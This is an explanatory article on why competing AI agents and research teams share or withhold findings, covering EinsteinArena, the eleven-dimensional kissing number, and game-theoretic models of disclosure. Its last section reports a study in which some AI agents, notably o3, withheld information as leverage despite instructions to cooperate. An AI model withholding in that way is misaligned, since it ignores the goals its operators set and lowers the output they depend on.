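# Incentives for sharing information among competing AI agents and research teams

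## What do competing agents share, and where does the conflict lie?

Incentives for sharing information are the rewards and rules that lead competitors working on the same problem to share their findings or withhold them. Scientific laboratories have long raced each other to discoveries while relying on each other's publications. AI agents are now in a similar position. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan, write code and run experiments over many steps with little supervision, and many agents with different owners now work on the same open research problems. One agent's findings could save the others a lot of wasted effort, but whether the others receive them depends largely on what the agent or its owner stands to gain or lose by sharing them.

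Much of the information worth sharing consists of partial results, which do not solve a problem but help someone else solve it. Examples include a construction that almost works, or a failed method together with the reason it failed. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that human research depends on partial results and that most AI systems for discovery waste them, because each run starts alone and later runs seldom use its findings. They built EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents compete for first place and can read each other's best solutions during the competition.

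### Rankings, rewards and disclosure

A leaderboard publicly ranks competitors by their best score on a shared task. A program called a verifier checks each submitted solution and returns its score. If the verifier is sound, competitors don't have to trust a rival's claim about how good a solution is.

Whether sharing puts an agent at a disadvantage depends on how scores determine rewards, not on the ranking alone. With an absolute reward, an agent that scores *s* receives f(*s*), whatever the others score. A rank reward depends on the agent's place, so it changes whenever a rival overtakes it. A group reward goes to every participant when the group as a whole does better.

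Suppose agent A scores 90, agent B scores 80, and A knows a trick that would lift B to 95. Under an absolute reward, A loses nothing by telling B. Under a rank reward, A loses first place. Under a group reward that pays everyone according to the best score anyone reaches, A gains by telling B because the best score rises from 90 to 95. Real settings usually mix these rewards (a scientist wants to be first and also wants the disease cured), and A might share the trick even under a pure rank reward if B had something good to offer in return. But the conflict comes from the rank reward, which can make information that is valuable to the group harmful to the agent that shares it.

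Disclosure means making a result, a method or a failure available to rivals. Withholding means keeping back information that would help a rival or the group. Disclosure is required when the rules of a contest impose it and voluntary when a competitor chooses it. This distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If the rules require an agent to publish its solution and a rival then improves on it, that is evidence that open solutions are useful, but not that the agent was willing to help.

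### How EinsteinArena works

Together AI, a cloud-computing company, built EinsteinArena with researchers at Stanford University and opened it on 19 March 2026. By May it had 15 active problems. The operators took them from the problems Google DeepMind had used for AlphaEvolve, its AI system for mathematical and algorithmic discovery. All are optimisation tasks, in which an agent looks for an arrangement of points, a function or a set of numbers that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible.

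Any agent can register by solving a small computational puzzle. Solving thousands of them would take a lot of computation, which discourages spam. The operators do not ask who owns an agent, so two names on the leaderboard could belong to one person, and an outsider cannot always tell who is competing with whom.

Each problem comes with a description, an exact format for solutions, a statement of whether high or low scores win, and a public verifier written in Python. Agents can run the verifier on their own machines, so they know what a solution will score before they submit it and before any rival learns that the solution exists.

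The leaderboard shows each agent's best solution so far, which anyone may download. A new submission replaces an agent's entry only if it improves on that agent's own record, and it takes first place only if it beats the current leader by a minimum margin, which the operators set separately for each problem. Bianchi and colleagues say the margin is meant to be small enough to encourage step-by-step improvement but large enough that rounding differences between computers cannot change the lead. The margin also prevents a rival from taking first place by downloading the leading solution and slightly changing a distant decimal digit.

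Every problem also has a discussion board, where agents can open threads and reply to each other after an automatic moderation check. Posting is optional, and the operators had in mind something like researchers' working notes, such as a construction that is not yet valid, the reason for trying a family of coordinates, or a warning about a numerical pitfall.

| What an agent may know | What the rules ask of it |
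|---|---|
| Its best submitted solution and the score | Required disclosure |
| The method and code that produced the solution | Voluntary disclosure |
| Failed attempts and why they failed | Voluntary disclosure |
| A better solution it has not yet submitted | Voluntary, until the agent wants the rank |

The first row shows a clever way to reward disclosure, since an agent can only get a place on the leaderboard by sharing its solution with its rivals. In the other rows, an agent can still withhold information. A list of coordinates does not contain the program that found them, although a capable rival may be able to infer a good deal from the list. Failures are even more likely to go unreported, because the platform does not store submissions that fall short of an agent's own best. If nobody describes a dead end on the discussion board, the next agent will probably try it too.

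By May 2026 the platform held new records on 11 of its 15 problems. The gains varied enormously. On a problem connected with the prime number theorem, the best score rose from 0.92129 to 0.99490. On the Tammes problem, which asks how far apart 50 points can be placed on a sphere, it rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. Bianchi and colleagues attribute most of the 11 records to agents building on one another's work, but not all 11 are evidence of rivals helping one another. Together AI's April announcement, *EinsteinArena* (2026), credits the record on the Erdős minimum overlap problem to the company's internal agents. The company's list from 1 April, *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026), already has the values for the Erdős, Tammes and flat-polynomial problems that Bianchi and colleagues give for May. On those three problems, at least, several more weeks of open competition brought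 no visible improvement.

### The kissing number in eleven dimensions

The platform's best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for circles on a flat surface and 12 for spheres in three dimensions, but it is unknown in eleven dimensions. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* recounts that the best eleven-dimensional construction had 582 spheres for roughly forty years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University in Finland, reached 592. AlphaEvolve raised the record to 593 in 2025.

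EinsteinArena asked for 594. A set of 594 spheres either fits or does not, and a verifier that returned only yes or no would have given the agents nothing to climb. The operators used a graded score instead. The verifier puts each sphere's centre at distance 2 from the origin, so that every sphere (of radius 1) touches the central one, and then adds up the overlaps:

C = Σ max(0, 2 − d),

where the sum runs over all pairs of outer spheres and d is the distance between the two centres. Spheres whose centres are at least 2 apart add nothing. A score of exactly zero means a valid construction, and lower is better. Under this rule a near miss earns a rank, and the rank makes the near miss public.

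The early submissions were far from valid. An agent called CHRONOS gradually reduced the overlap between the spheres. Another, called Gradient, found a different arrangement with a total overlap of 0.156, and several agents spent some time making small improvements to it. On 8 April 2026, the agent alpha_omega_agents submitted a new arrangement, not a refinement of the old one, in which the spheres still overlapped slightly, by 0.0119. Together AI describes the next few hours as a scramble in which agents refined this construction and traded first place.

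The agent KawaiiCorgi started from the published construction and replaced the official score, which is awkward to optimise directly, with a simpler target. For centres at distance 2 from the origin, two spheres just touch when the inner product of their position vectors equals 2. KawaiiCorgi minimised the sum of squared differences from that value using LSQR, a standard method for large least-squares problems. The remaining overlap fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot measure overlaps that small, so the operators had to rewrite the verifier overnight, and it eventually worked to 80 digits.

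Even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ makes an arrangement invalid. But KawaiiCorgi found that most of the inner products were now extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 or 1, which suggested that an exact arrangement existed close to the approximate one. It rounded them to those values and got a provably valid set of 594 spheres, one more than the record.

Together AI credits this last refinement to several agents working together, whereas Bianchi and colleagues, in a later paper, credit KawaiiCorgi with both the new target and the rounding. In both accounts, the winner started from a rival's construction, which it could get without the rival's goodwill because the rules had made it public.

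The step from 594 to 604 happened differently. Bianchi and colleagues write, "we had agents build on their result". The same two techniques produced 600 spheres fairly easily. An analysis then showed that the constructions from 594 to 600 all shared a core of 496 vectors. Keeping that core and allowing coordinates that involve thirds and the square root of 2, where the earlier work had used only whole numbers, made room for 108 other vectors, for a total of 604. The agents had this construction by 11 April, three days after the near-valid one appeared.

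The mathematical result is secure. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved Kissing Numbers in Seventeen Through Twenty-One Dimensions*, keep a table of the best known bounds, and its updated version lists 604 for dimension 11, against an upper bound of 868. But the extension is much weaker evidence about rivals than the part before it, because agents that the platform's operators set to work on a common task presumably had little to lose by using each other's findings. Open competition produced one of the eleven spheres gained over the old record, and the operators' follow-up produced the other ten, although it relied heavily on techniques and structure from the competition. Retellings tend to blur the distinction between the two stages. For example, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, attribute the whole rise from 593 to 604 to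 agents inspecting and extending each other's submissions.

### Two questions the case leaves open

Bianchi and colleagues say they do not know how their leaderboard affects the agents. It may help them coordinate, but it may also favour "short-horizon score chasing" over work that yields no score for a long time but may yield a large gain later.

The kissing number problem can be read as evidence for or against score chasing. Several agents spent their effort making small improvements to an arrangement that could never work, which looks like score chasing. Then one agent found a new geometry, which looks like the opposite. The graded score makes the case harder to interpret, because it put the new geometry at the top of the leaderboard while it was still invalid. Nobody recorded how long alpha_omega_agents had worked on it without a score, or whether other agents dropped equally good ideas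 because small improvements raised their scores sooner. Abandoned directions leave no submissions, so a list of successful submissions cannot show how many there were.

The other open question is why agents share information when the platform rewards them for beating each other. The kissing number result needed information to pass between competitors. They shared it partly because they had to, since the most important handover, from alpha_omega_agents to KawaiiCorgi, happened through required disclosure.

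Participants also shared information voluntarily. On the kissing number's discussion board, 34% of posts dealt with the hidden structure of the configurations, which gave rivals useful information beyond scores. A student named Justin Kang worked with the agent ClaudeExplorer on another problem, the second autocorrelation inequality. Kang's account, *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026), describes reaching first place and setting up a repository with the best solutions, the optimiser code and a handoff document so that others could continue. A rival, JSAgent, took the lead in April, and ClaudeExplorer later regained it.

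It is hard to tell from the posts on the discussion boards why agents share information. An agent might post because it expects useful replies. Its owner might care more about the mathematics, or about a reputation for openness, than about the ranking. Or the language model might explain its work to anyone who asks, without weighing the downsides. The posts fit all of these explanations, but agents would respond very differently to a change in the rules depending on which is true. There is also no record of what agents held back, so it is impossible to say whether they shared most of what they knew or very little.

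Even who borrowed from whom is partly a guess, because Bianchi and colleagues infer it from resemblance. They reduce each kissing-number submission to 140 numerical features and treat the most similar earlier submission as its parent if the two are similar enough. For submissions by different agents, they set the threshold by hand, and it requires a distance below roughly 73% of the typical distance between two submissions. If two agents arrived at the same geometry independently, one would appear to have borrowed from the other. That is tolerable for a history of the search, but it would make the method an unreliable basis for lineage credit, which gives credit to those whose earlier work a solution was built on.

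In a talk on the platform, AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026), James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said that no single agent could have solved the problem alone. According to the written summary published with it, the talk offers no controlled comparison that separates the effect of collaboration from that of the amount of computing and searching. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to run similar agents with similar resources on the same problem, with and without the ranking. To measure the effect of sharing, they would have to vary only the agents' access to each other's solutions.

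The closest contrast is the Station, a multi-agent environment in which agents pursue a shared research goal without a central coordinator. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reports that its agents found new exact 604-point configurations in dimension 11, along with theorems explaining how their constructions work. Agents can therefore reach 604 points without competing for a leaderboard. But EinsteinArena had already shown that 604 was possible, which gave the Station's agents a considerable advantage, and it is unclear whether they would have found such a configuration first.

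EinsteinArena has also had less successful cases under the same rules. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, more than ten agents had submitted 22 different constructions and opened 37 discussion threads by mid-April, sharing partial results and debugging code. None of the constructions had beaten the solution that Together AI's own agents found at the outset.

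## When does it pay a competitor to share?

We can't tell from the posts on EinsteinArena's discussion boards why an agent would help its rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can at least show when an agent that cares only about its own reward would help them. Two agents and one partial result are enough to set up the problem.

### One partial result and two agents

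Agents A and B are each trying to solve the same problem, and A holds a partial result. If A keeps it, A solves the problem with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. If A shares it, B's chance rises to 0.5 and A's stays the same. The agents succeed or fail independently. The prize is worth 1, and they split it if both succeed.

If A withholds, it wins the whole prize when it succeeds and B fails (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40) and half the prize when both succeed (0.5 × 0.2 × ½ = 0.05), so it can expect 0.45 of the prize. If A shares, the same calculation gives 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The chance that at least one agent solves the problem (one minus the chance that both fail) is 0.60 if A withholds and 0.75 if it shares.

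| | A withholds | A shares |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected prize | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| B's expected prize | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Chance that someone solves the problem | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If only the prize is at stake, A withholds. But B gains three times as much from A's sharing (0.225) as A loses (0.075), so B's gain is more than enough to compensate A.

Lineage credit is one way to make sharing worthwhile. Suppose A receives a fraction *f* of whatever B wins using A's result. A expects to win 0.45 without sharing. If A shares, A and B each expect to win 0.375 before any credit, so A does at least as well by sharing if 0.375 + 0.375*f* ≥ 0.45, that is, if *f* is at least 20%. At exactly 20%, B still keeps 0.30, twice what it could expect without A's help. This works only if someone can establish that B used A's result.

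The other way is to make A's reward depend partly on the group. Let rank count for a fraction *w* of A's reward and the group's success for the rest. A then shares if

0.375*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.45*w* + 0.60(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≤ 2/3. A can care twice as much about winning as about whether anyone solves the problem, and it will still share.

These thresholds depend on how strong A is. Let *a* be A's chance of solving the problem, and suppose that sharing raises B's chance from *b* to *b*′. A's expected prize without sharing is *a*(1 − *b*/2). Sharing lowers it by *a*(*b*′ − *b*)/2 and raises the group's chance of a solution by (1 − *a*)(*b*′ − *b*). A stronger agent therefore loses more by sharing, and the group gains less because the agent would probably have solved the problem anyway. If A's chance were 0.9 instead of 0.5, rank could count for at most about 18% of A's reward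 for sharing to be worthwhile. With lineage credit, A would need almost half of B's winnings.

Several conditions in the example discourage A from sharing. A gets no credit for the partial result itself, B could never have found it alone, and B has nothing to offer in return. Economists and philosophers of science have studied what happens when these conditions change.

### Credit for each stage

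Most long research projects pass through stages, and a journal or leaderboard can reward each stage instead of only the final solution. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, model such a project as a treasure hunt. No agent can start a stage without the solution to the one before it, and the first agent to publish a stage's solution collects its reward. An agent that finishes a stage can publish at once, or keep quiet and start on the next stage while its rivals are still working on the last one. Each agent takes a random amount of time to finish a stage, and its chance of finishing in the next hour does not depend on how long it has already worked.

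Take two equally able agents and two stages, where the second stage takes twice as long as the first on average. The rewards are R₁ and R₂. Agent A has just finished the first stage. If it publishes, it collects R₁ and has an even chance at the second stage, so it can expect R₁ + R₂/2. If it keeps quiet, A works on the hard stage while B works on the easy one, and B finishes first with probability 2/3. In that case B publishes and takes R₁, and the two race evenly for R₂. With probability 1/3, A finishes first and collects both rewards. Keeping quiet is therefore worth

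⅓(R₁ + R₂) + ⅔(R₂/2) = R₁/3 + 2R₂/3,

and publishing is better whenever 4R₁ > R₂. The first stage is half as much work as the second, but it needs to carry only a quarter of the second's reward. A publishes because B might otherwise reach the same result and claim it.

Banerjee and colleagues extend this to any number of agents. Suppose that the stages form a single line and that a stage which is twice as hard for one agent is twice as hard for all of them. Then everyone publishing at once is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to do otherwise, if every earlier stage *u* and later stage *v* satisfy

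R*ᵤ*s*ᵤ* / R*ᵥ*s*ᵥ* ≥ α.

Here s measures how easy a stage is, so R × s is the reward relative to the expected work. α is the most capable agent's share of all agents' total capability, so it is 1/2 with two equal agents and 1/10 with ten. Sharing is easier to reward when there are more competitors, because one of them will probably reach the stage soon and claim it.

Rewards proportional to difficulty always meet this condition. It still holds if whoever sets the rewards misjudges the difficulty by up to a third in either direction with two equal agents, or by up to about 80% with ten.

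If only the last stage earns a reward, every agent's best strategy is to withhold its results, and the project takes much longer. With *n* equal agents and *m* equally hard stages, the project takes *m*/*n* units of time if everyone shares. If nobody shares, each agent has to complete every stage alone, and for projects with many stages the expected time is roughly proportional to *m*, however many agents take part.

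Stage rewards also work badly when one agent can do something its rivals can't. In the most general version of the model, agents may differ from stage to stage, and the left side of the condition depends on how fast the rivals could finish the stage. If they would need a very long time, the agent that has finished it risks little by waiting to share. This kind of credit is therefore least effective at getting agents to share unusual partial results, which may be the ones the group most needs.

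Secret coalitions cause a similar problem. A coalition whose members share privately behaves like one large agent, so α becomes its share of total ability. EinsteinArena's operators do not ask who owns an agent. An owner who secretly ran five of ten equal agents there would raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Uneven stages and deadlines

*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) studies the same choice with two scientists who each complete a step with probability *p* in every period. If all steps are equally hard and earn equal credit, publishing each step immediately is better than saving them all for the end. This remains true when the competition stops at a fixed date, so a near deadline alone is not a reason to hide a result that earns credit. Boyer compares only strategies that a scientist fixes at the start, not ones that respond to what the rival does.

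The answer changes when the steps are uneven. With two equally hard steps worth v₁ and v₂, a scientist should withhold the first if

v₂ > v₁ (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

When research is hard and *p* is small, this means the second step is worth about twice the first. The condition from Banerjee and colleagues gives the same factor of two for two equal agents. Similarly, if both steps earn the same credit but the second is more than about twice as easy, the scientist should keep the first result secret and try to finish both before the rival catches up.

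Boyer illustrates the choice with the invention of the laser. In the summer of 1958, the physicists Schawlow and Townes worked out how a laser could function. They published the idea and applied for a patent before they had built a laser, and they got the patent. If they had waited, it would certainly have gone to another scientist, Gould, who filed a similar application in March 1959. But their paper also set off a race among American laboratories, which probably kept them from building the first working laser themselves. Maiman built it in May 1960.

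Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, uses essentially the same race as Banerjee and colleagues to explain why scientists share as much as they do. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm that findings belong to the whole scientific community.) Heesen requires that, for every scientist, credit relative to expected work never rises from one stage to the next. This stricter condition gives a stronger result: publishing each stage immediately is the only equilibrium, and anyone who deviates from it loses credit.

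For more than two agents, Banerjee and colleagues could rule out other equilibria only by assuming that a sufficiently strong group commits to sharing in advance. They point to the Polymath project, an online collaboration on unsolved mathematical problems, where a core group of mathematicians made this commitment and others followed.

In one of Heesen's examples, two stages carry 16 units of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both publish, the fast scientist can expect 24 units and the slow one 8. Withholding while the other publishes would lower the fast scientist's expected credit to 23.25 and the slow one's to 5.75. In another example, the two are equally fast, but the second stage takes only a third as long as the first. If both publish, each expects 16. A scientist who withholds while the other publishes expects 17, so both end up withholding and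 again expect 16 each, because the total credit is fixed. Their withholding delays the solution, which harms everyone else waiting for it.

Competitors can learn to share without doing these calculations. Heesen also considers scientists who usually repeat their last choice, occasionally try something else, and keep the change if it earned more credit. If the credit condition holds and they experiment rarely enough, these scientists eventually share everything in nearly all rounds. The same would presumably apply to AI agents that learn from their rewards by trial and error.

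These results may not apply to a leaderboard, because the models treat credit as permanent, as it is for a scientist who publishes first. An agent leads a leaderboard only until someone beats its score, and publishing its solution helps rivals do that. In the kissing number contest, the lead earned by a near miss could be gone within hours. If only the final ranking counts, an agent gets no credit for having led earlier, so it should hold back its best solution until just before the contest closes.

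The second reason is that many useful findings earn no credit. Strevens (2015), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that the reward for being first encourages scientists to keep data, techniques and early ideas secret until they have a discovery to publish. Heesen accepts that the credit model covers only results large enough to publish, and suggests giving credit for smaller contributions if people want scientists to share them. On EinsteinArena, the method behind a solution and the reasons for a failure earn no place on the leaderboard, so under the credit model an agent has no reason to post them.

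In the models, agents also make their discoveries independently. This may not hold for AI agents, because agents running on the same language model may well have the same idea at about the same time. Withholding would then be riskier, and sharing would be in an agent's interest more often than the formulas imply.

Rewards that make everyone share can also affect which tasks they work on. When a project branches, so that several tasks are open at once, Banerjee and colleagues need a stricter condition to ensure sharing: the reward for an earlier task, relative to the expected work, must be at least as high as for any task that depends on it. In the resulting equilibrium, the agents generally all work on the same task and move on together. This loses no time if every agent finds the same tasks hard, but with specialists it can be much slower than dividing up the tasks. Suppose there are 20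 separate tasks and 20 agents, each of which needs one day on average for its own speciality and 19 days for any other task. Working through the tasks together takes 10 days on average, compared with under 4 if each agent does its own. When all agents find the same tasks hard, rewards in exact proportion to difficulty remove the incentive to crowd together, because every open task is equally attractive.

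### Sharing in the hope of a reply

Agents may also share without any credit if they expect something useful back. In the example with A and B, A would gain by sharing if B answered with a finding that raised A's own chance from 0.5 to more than 0.6. But once B has A's result, answering is no longer in B's interest, because an answer that raised A's chance to 0.6 would reduce B's expected prize from 0.375 to 0.35. If A foresees this, it keeps its result to itself.

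Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between scientists who ask each other for data or materials, such as a cell line. In a single exchange, each scientist does better by refusing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both shared than if both refused.

Repetition can solve the problem. In the repeated version of the model, the scientists do not know how many exchanges are still to come, and each stops sharing for good once the other has refused. Mutual sharing can then last if

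(gain from refusing once) / (value of the other's materials per round) ≤ expected number of further rounds.

For example, if refusing to share raises a scientist's expected prize by 0.1 and the other's materials are worth 0.05 each time, sharing is worthwhile only when both expect at least two more rounds. A bigger prize makes sharing harder to sustain because refusing brings a larger gain. Sharing is most likely between equally matched scientists, since a scientist who is well ahead gains more by refusing.

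Unlike credit for stages, this kind of sharing is vulnerable to deadlines. A scientist about to retire has no future favours to lose, and neither does an agent in the last hours of a contest. An agent that can come back under another name never has much to lose if others refuse to share with it.

Repetition also makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to refuse, both refuse, and neither has a reason to change. In *Expectations of reciprocity when competitors share information*, Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2020) tested the effect of these expectations in a laboratory game with an uncertain end, in which participants could pass information back and forth. Participants' beliefs about whether the other player intended to reciprocate affected sharing more than the other player's ability to reciprocate. This suggests that knowing how a rival usually behaves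 would encourage sharing more than knowing how capable it is.

Giving a conference talk is a different kind of exchange because the audience may use the result without crediting the speaker. Haeussler and colleagues find that in a field with only two scientists, nobody else can check who had the idea, so a scientist keeps quiet unless the feedback is very valuable. In a larger field, the risk of exposure can make listeners give credit, so presenting may be worthwhile.

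In some exchanges, a rival cannot reply at all unless it hears the idea first. Economists have modelled this as a conversation between two competing firms that take turns. A firm can come up with the next idea only if the other has told it the previous one, and it then succeeds with probability *p*. Every idea lowers production costs, but each saves only a fraction β of what the one before it saved. The firms compete for a fraction θ of their customers and have the rest to themselves. Telling the truth at every turn pays for both if

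*p*β ≥ θ.

With *p* = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the firms keep talking as long as they compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers. A firm that keeps an idea to itself gains an advantage over its rival, but it ends the conversation and loses the improvements the rival might have sent back. If the firms could produce their next ideas without hearing each other's, they would never gain from honest exchange. Each could pass on a worthless idea and keep receiving good ones, since in this model nobody can detect a lie until the conversation is over.

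When two agents compete only with each other, and only for rank, θ = 1 and the condition can't hold, because one agent's gain is always the other's loss. For conversation to be worthwhile, the rivals need some benefit that they don't take from each other. A group reward would provide one, as would a leaderboard with more competitors, where A and B might both overtake C by exchanging ideas.

The same model shows why rough ideas may spread widely while well-developed ones stay with the few firms that worked on them. Suppose two firms have finished a conversation, and one considers telling a third firm about the idea. It would have to give away everything it has learned in the hope of getting one more improvement back. With θ = 0.1 and the same values of *p* and β, it passes the idea on only if the first conversation produced six improvements or fewer.

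A competitor that is ahead may share a result to persuade its rival to give up. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* analyses a leading firm that reveals intermediate results for this reason. When the firms would compete only weakly in the product market, the leader reveals results that are promising enough, but may keep very good ones secret. It also becomes more secretive the more a disclosure would help the rival. An agent that takes a large lead on a leaderboard and publishes its result early could likewise lead others to give up. The group would get the result but might lose some competitors who could have improved it.

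### Findings that do not change who wins

Strevens proposes a different solution, in which all competitors agree in advance to share everything. In this model, unlike in the race models, the research may fail altogether, so sharing can increase the total credit. Strevens distinguishes a team's chance of ever making the discovery from its chance of being first when both teams would have made it. If sharing raises every team's chance of making the discovery and doesn't change its chance of being first in those cases, self-interested teams have a reason to sign the agreement.

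Some people apply this reasoning to companies racing to develop very capable AI systems. They doubt that credit for each stage would lead these companies to share, because most of the profit comes from the last few steps, when there is a system to sell. But they expect safety research to have little effect on who wins the race, so even bitter rivals could agree to share their safety findings while keeping secret whatever would help a competitor build a more capable system.

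The example with A and B shows that this argument needs a stricter condition than it first appears to. When both agents succeed, they split the prize, which is equivalent to each having an even chance of being first, whether or not A shares. By Strevens's second measure, A's disclosure therefore does not change who wins. But A still loses 0.075, because B succeeds more often and A has to split the prize more often. If only A discloses, any help to B reduces A's expected payoff.

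A mutual exchange can leave both competitors better off, depending on how it divides the gains between them. If A and B swap findings and both chances of solving the problem rise by half, to 0.75 and 0.30, A's expected prize rises from 0.45 to about 0.64 and B's from 0.15 to about 0.19, so both should agree. If the swap instead lifts both chances to 0.6, the group's chance of a solution is slightly higher, at 0.84 instead of 0.825. But A's expected prize falls from 0.45 to 0.42, even though A is more likely to solve the problem than before the swap. A leader whose findings would help its rival much more than the rival's would help it will refuse such an agreement unless someone compensates it.

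The argument does hold for findings that give B no help in winning. Sharing them does not lower A's rank, so even a very small group reward, or a slight concern for how things turn out, is enough to make sharing worthwhile. In the original example, the group's success had to count for a third of A's reward. A still has no competitive reason to share these findings, however, and writing them up takes time.

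It is also hard to tell which findings are neutral. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably is a safety finding, but it also improves the product. On EinsteinArena, a warning about a numerical pitfall may look harmless but could save a rival days of wasted work. The same is true of most reports of failed attempts. An agreement that covers only neutral findings would probably leave each competitor to judge its own, and a competitor that wants to win has a strong incentive to decide that few qualify.

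## Do AI agents share with one another when they could withhold?

Researchers can use game theory to work out when sharing benefits an agent, but agents built on language models may not behave accordingly. They might help a rival to their own disadvantage, or withhold information they would lose nothing by sending. Needless withholding is fairly easy to test for, because an experimenter can remove every disadvantage of sharing and see whether the agents still refuse.

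### When sending information is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether AI agents share information when they could withhold it. Ten agents, all using the same language model, work for a fictional company for twenty rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks open, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as many times as it likes. A public directory lists who holds what, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy.

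An agent earns $10,000 for submitting a finished task, and the agents that supplied the pieces earn nothing. But every agent's instructions are to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system, so sending a piece helps with the sender's assigned goal without changing its own revenue.

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each, then repeated the game with one side of the exchange automated. As a ceiling, they use a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits at once, which completes 204 tasks on average.

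| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

*Tasks completed, as a share of the ceiling*

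The models' results differed widely, even though the game has an obvious best strategy. OpenAI's o3 finished about a fifth as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro and a third as many as o3-mini, a weaker OpenAI model. Across all eight models, general ability (measured by rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers) had almost no correlation with the number of tasks finished. Ability clearly didn't guarantee cooperation, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

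### Unwilling or incompetent?

A low total could mean that agents refuse to send information or that they play badly, and the automated versions of the game separate these explanations. When the software answered every request, so that agents only had to ask and submit, o3 rose from 17% of the ceiling to 95%. When the software made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them, o3 stayed at 15%. It could evidently do the work, but it lost most of its output when agents had to send each other information. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, doing well when the software made its requests and badly when it had to make them itself.

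The test is less convincing for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also count among the uncooperative models. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. Automating the requests cut its output from 50% of the ceiling to 17%. Unwillingness alone doesn't easily explain that drop, because an agent that refuses to share should do no worse when it receives more requests. With requests automated, o3-mini also failed to submit about 40% of the tasks for which it already had every piece. Perhaps the number of requests overwhelmed it. GPT-5-mini shows a similar drop, so the automated-request test probably measures an agent's ability to handle many requests as well as its willingness to help.

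The evidence for o3 is more direct. The agents wrote down private thoughts each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding and leverage. The phrases appeared in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The figure for o3-mini was 0.1%, even though its runs in this sample averaged only 27 completed tasks.

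Yadav and colleagues conclude that the poor cooperators understood the game and made deliberate strategic choices. But misunderstanding may also have played a part. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", as if sending a piece meant losing it. The instructions printed in the paper tell agents to "transfer" information and don't mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could discover this by checking its own list, but only after it had sent something.

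The other reason is that withholding may have increased an agent's revenue. Sending a piece costs nothing in any single exchange, but these agents dealt with each other for twenty rounds. If the other nine share only in return for something, an agent that gives its pieces away has less to trade later. So an o3 agent surrounded by copies of itself might have earned more by bargaining, though it would still have been ignoring its instructions.

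### A bonus, a protocol and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies in separate sets of runs. In the first, they paid the sender $1,000, or 10% of what a task earns, for each piece of information it shared truthfully. In the second, they kept the general appeal to cooperate and added a short protocol telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for, and submit as soon as they could. In the third, they hid the board that showed every agent's revenue.

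| Model | Ordinary game | Bonus | Protocol | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 163 | 165 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 126 | 140 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 123 | 129 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 137 | 166 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 137 | 157 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 68 | 75 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 100 | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 14 | 19 | 25 |

*Average number of tasks completed, where the ceiling is 204*

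The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the ceiling, but barely affected the two best cooperators. The bonus was more generous than "10%" suggests, because a task needs four pieces and the senders could together earn up to $4,000 on it.

The protocol helped most models more than the bonus did, including GPT-5-mini, whose output it doubled. This counts against the idea that GPT-5-mini was unwilling to share, because telling an agent that withholds out of self-interest to send what others ask for gives it no new reason to do so. It seems more likely that GPT-5-mini hadn't worked out what cooperating meant in this game, or didn't treat a vague appeal to cooperate as an order.

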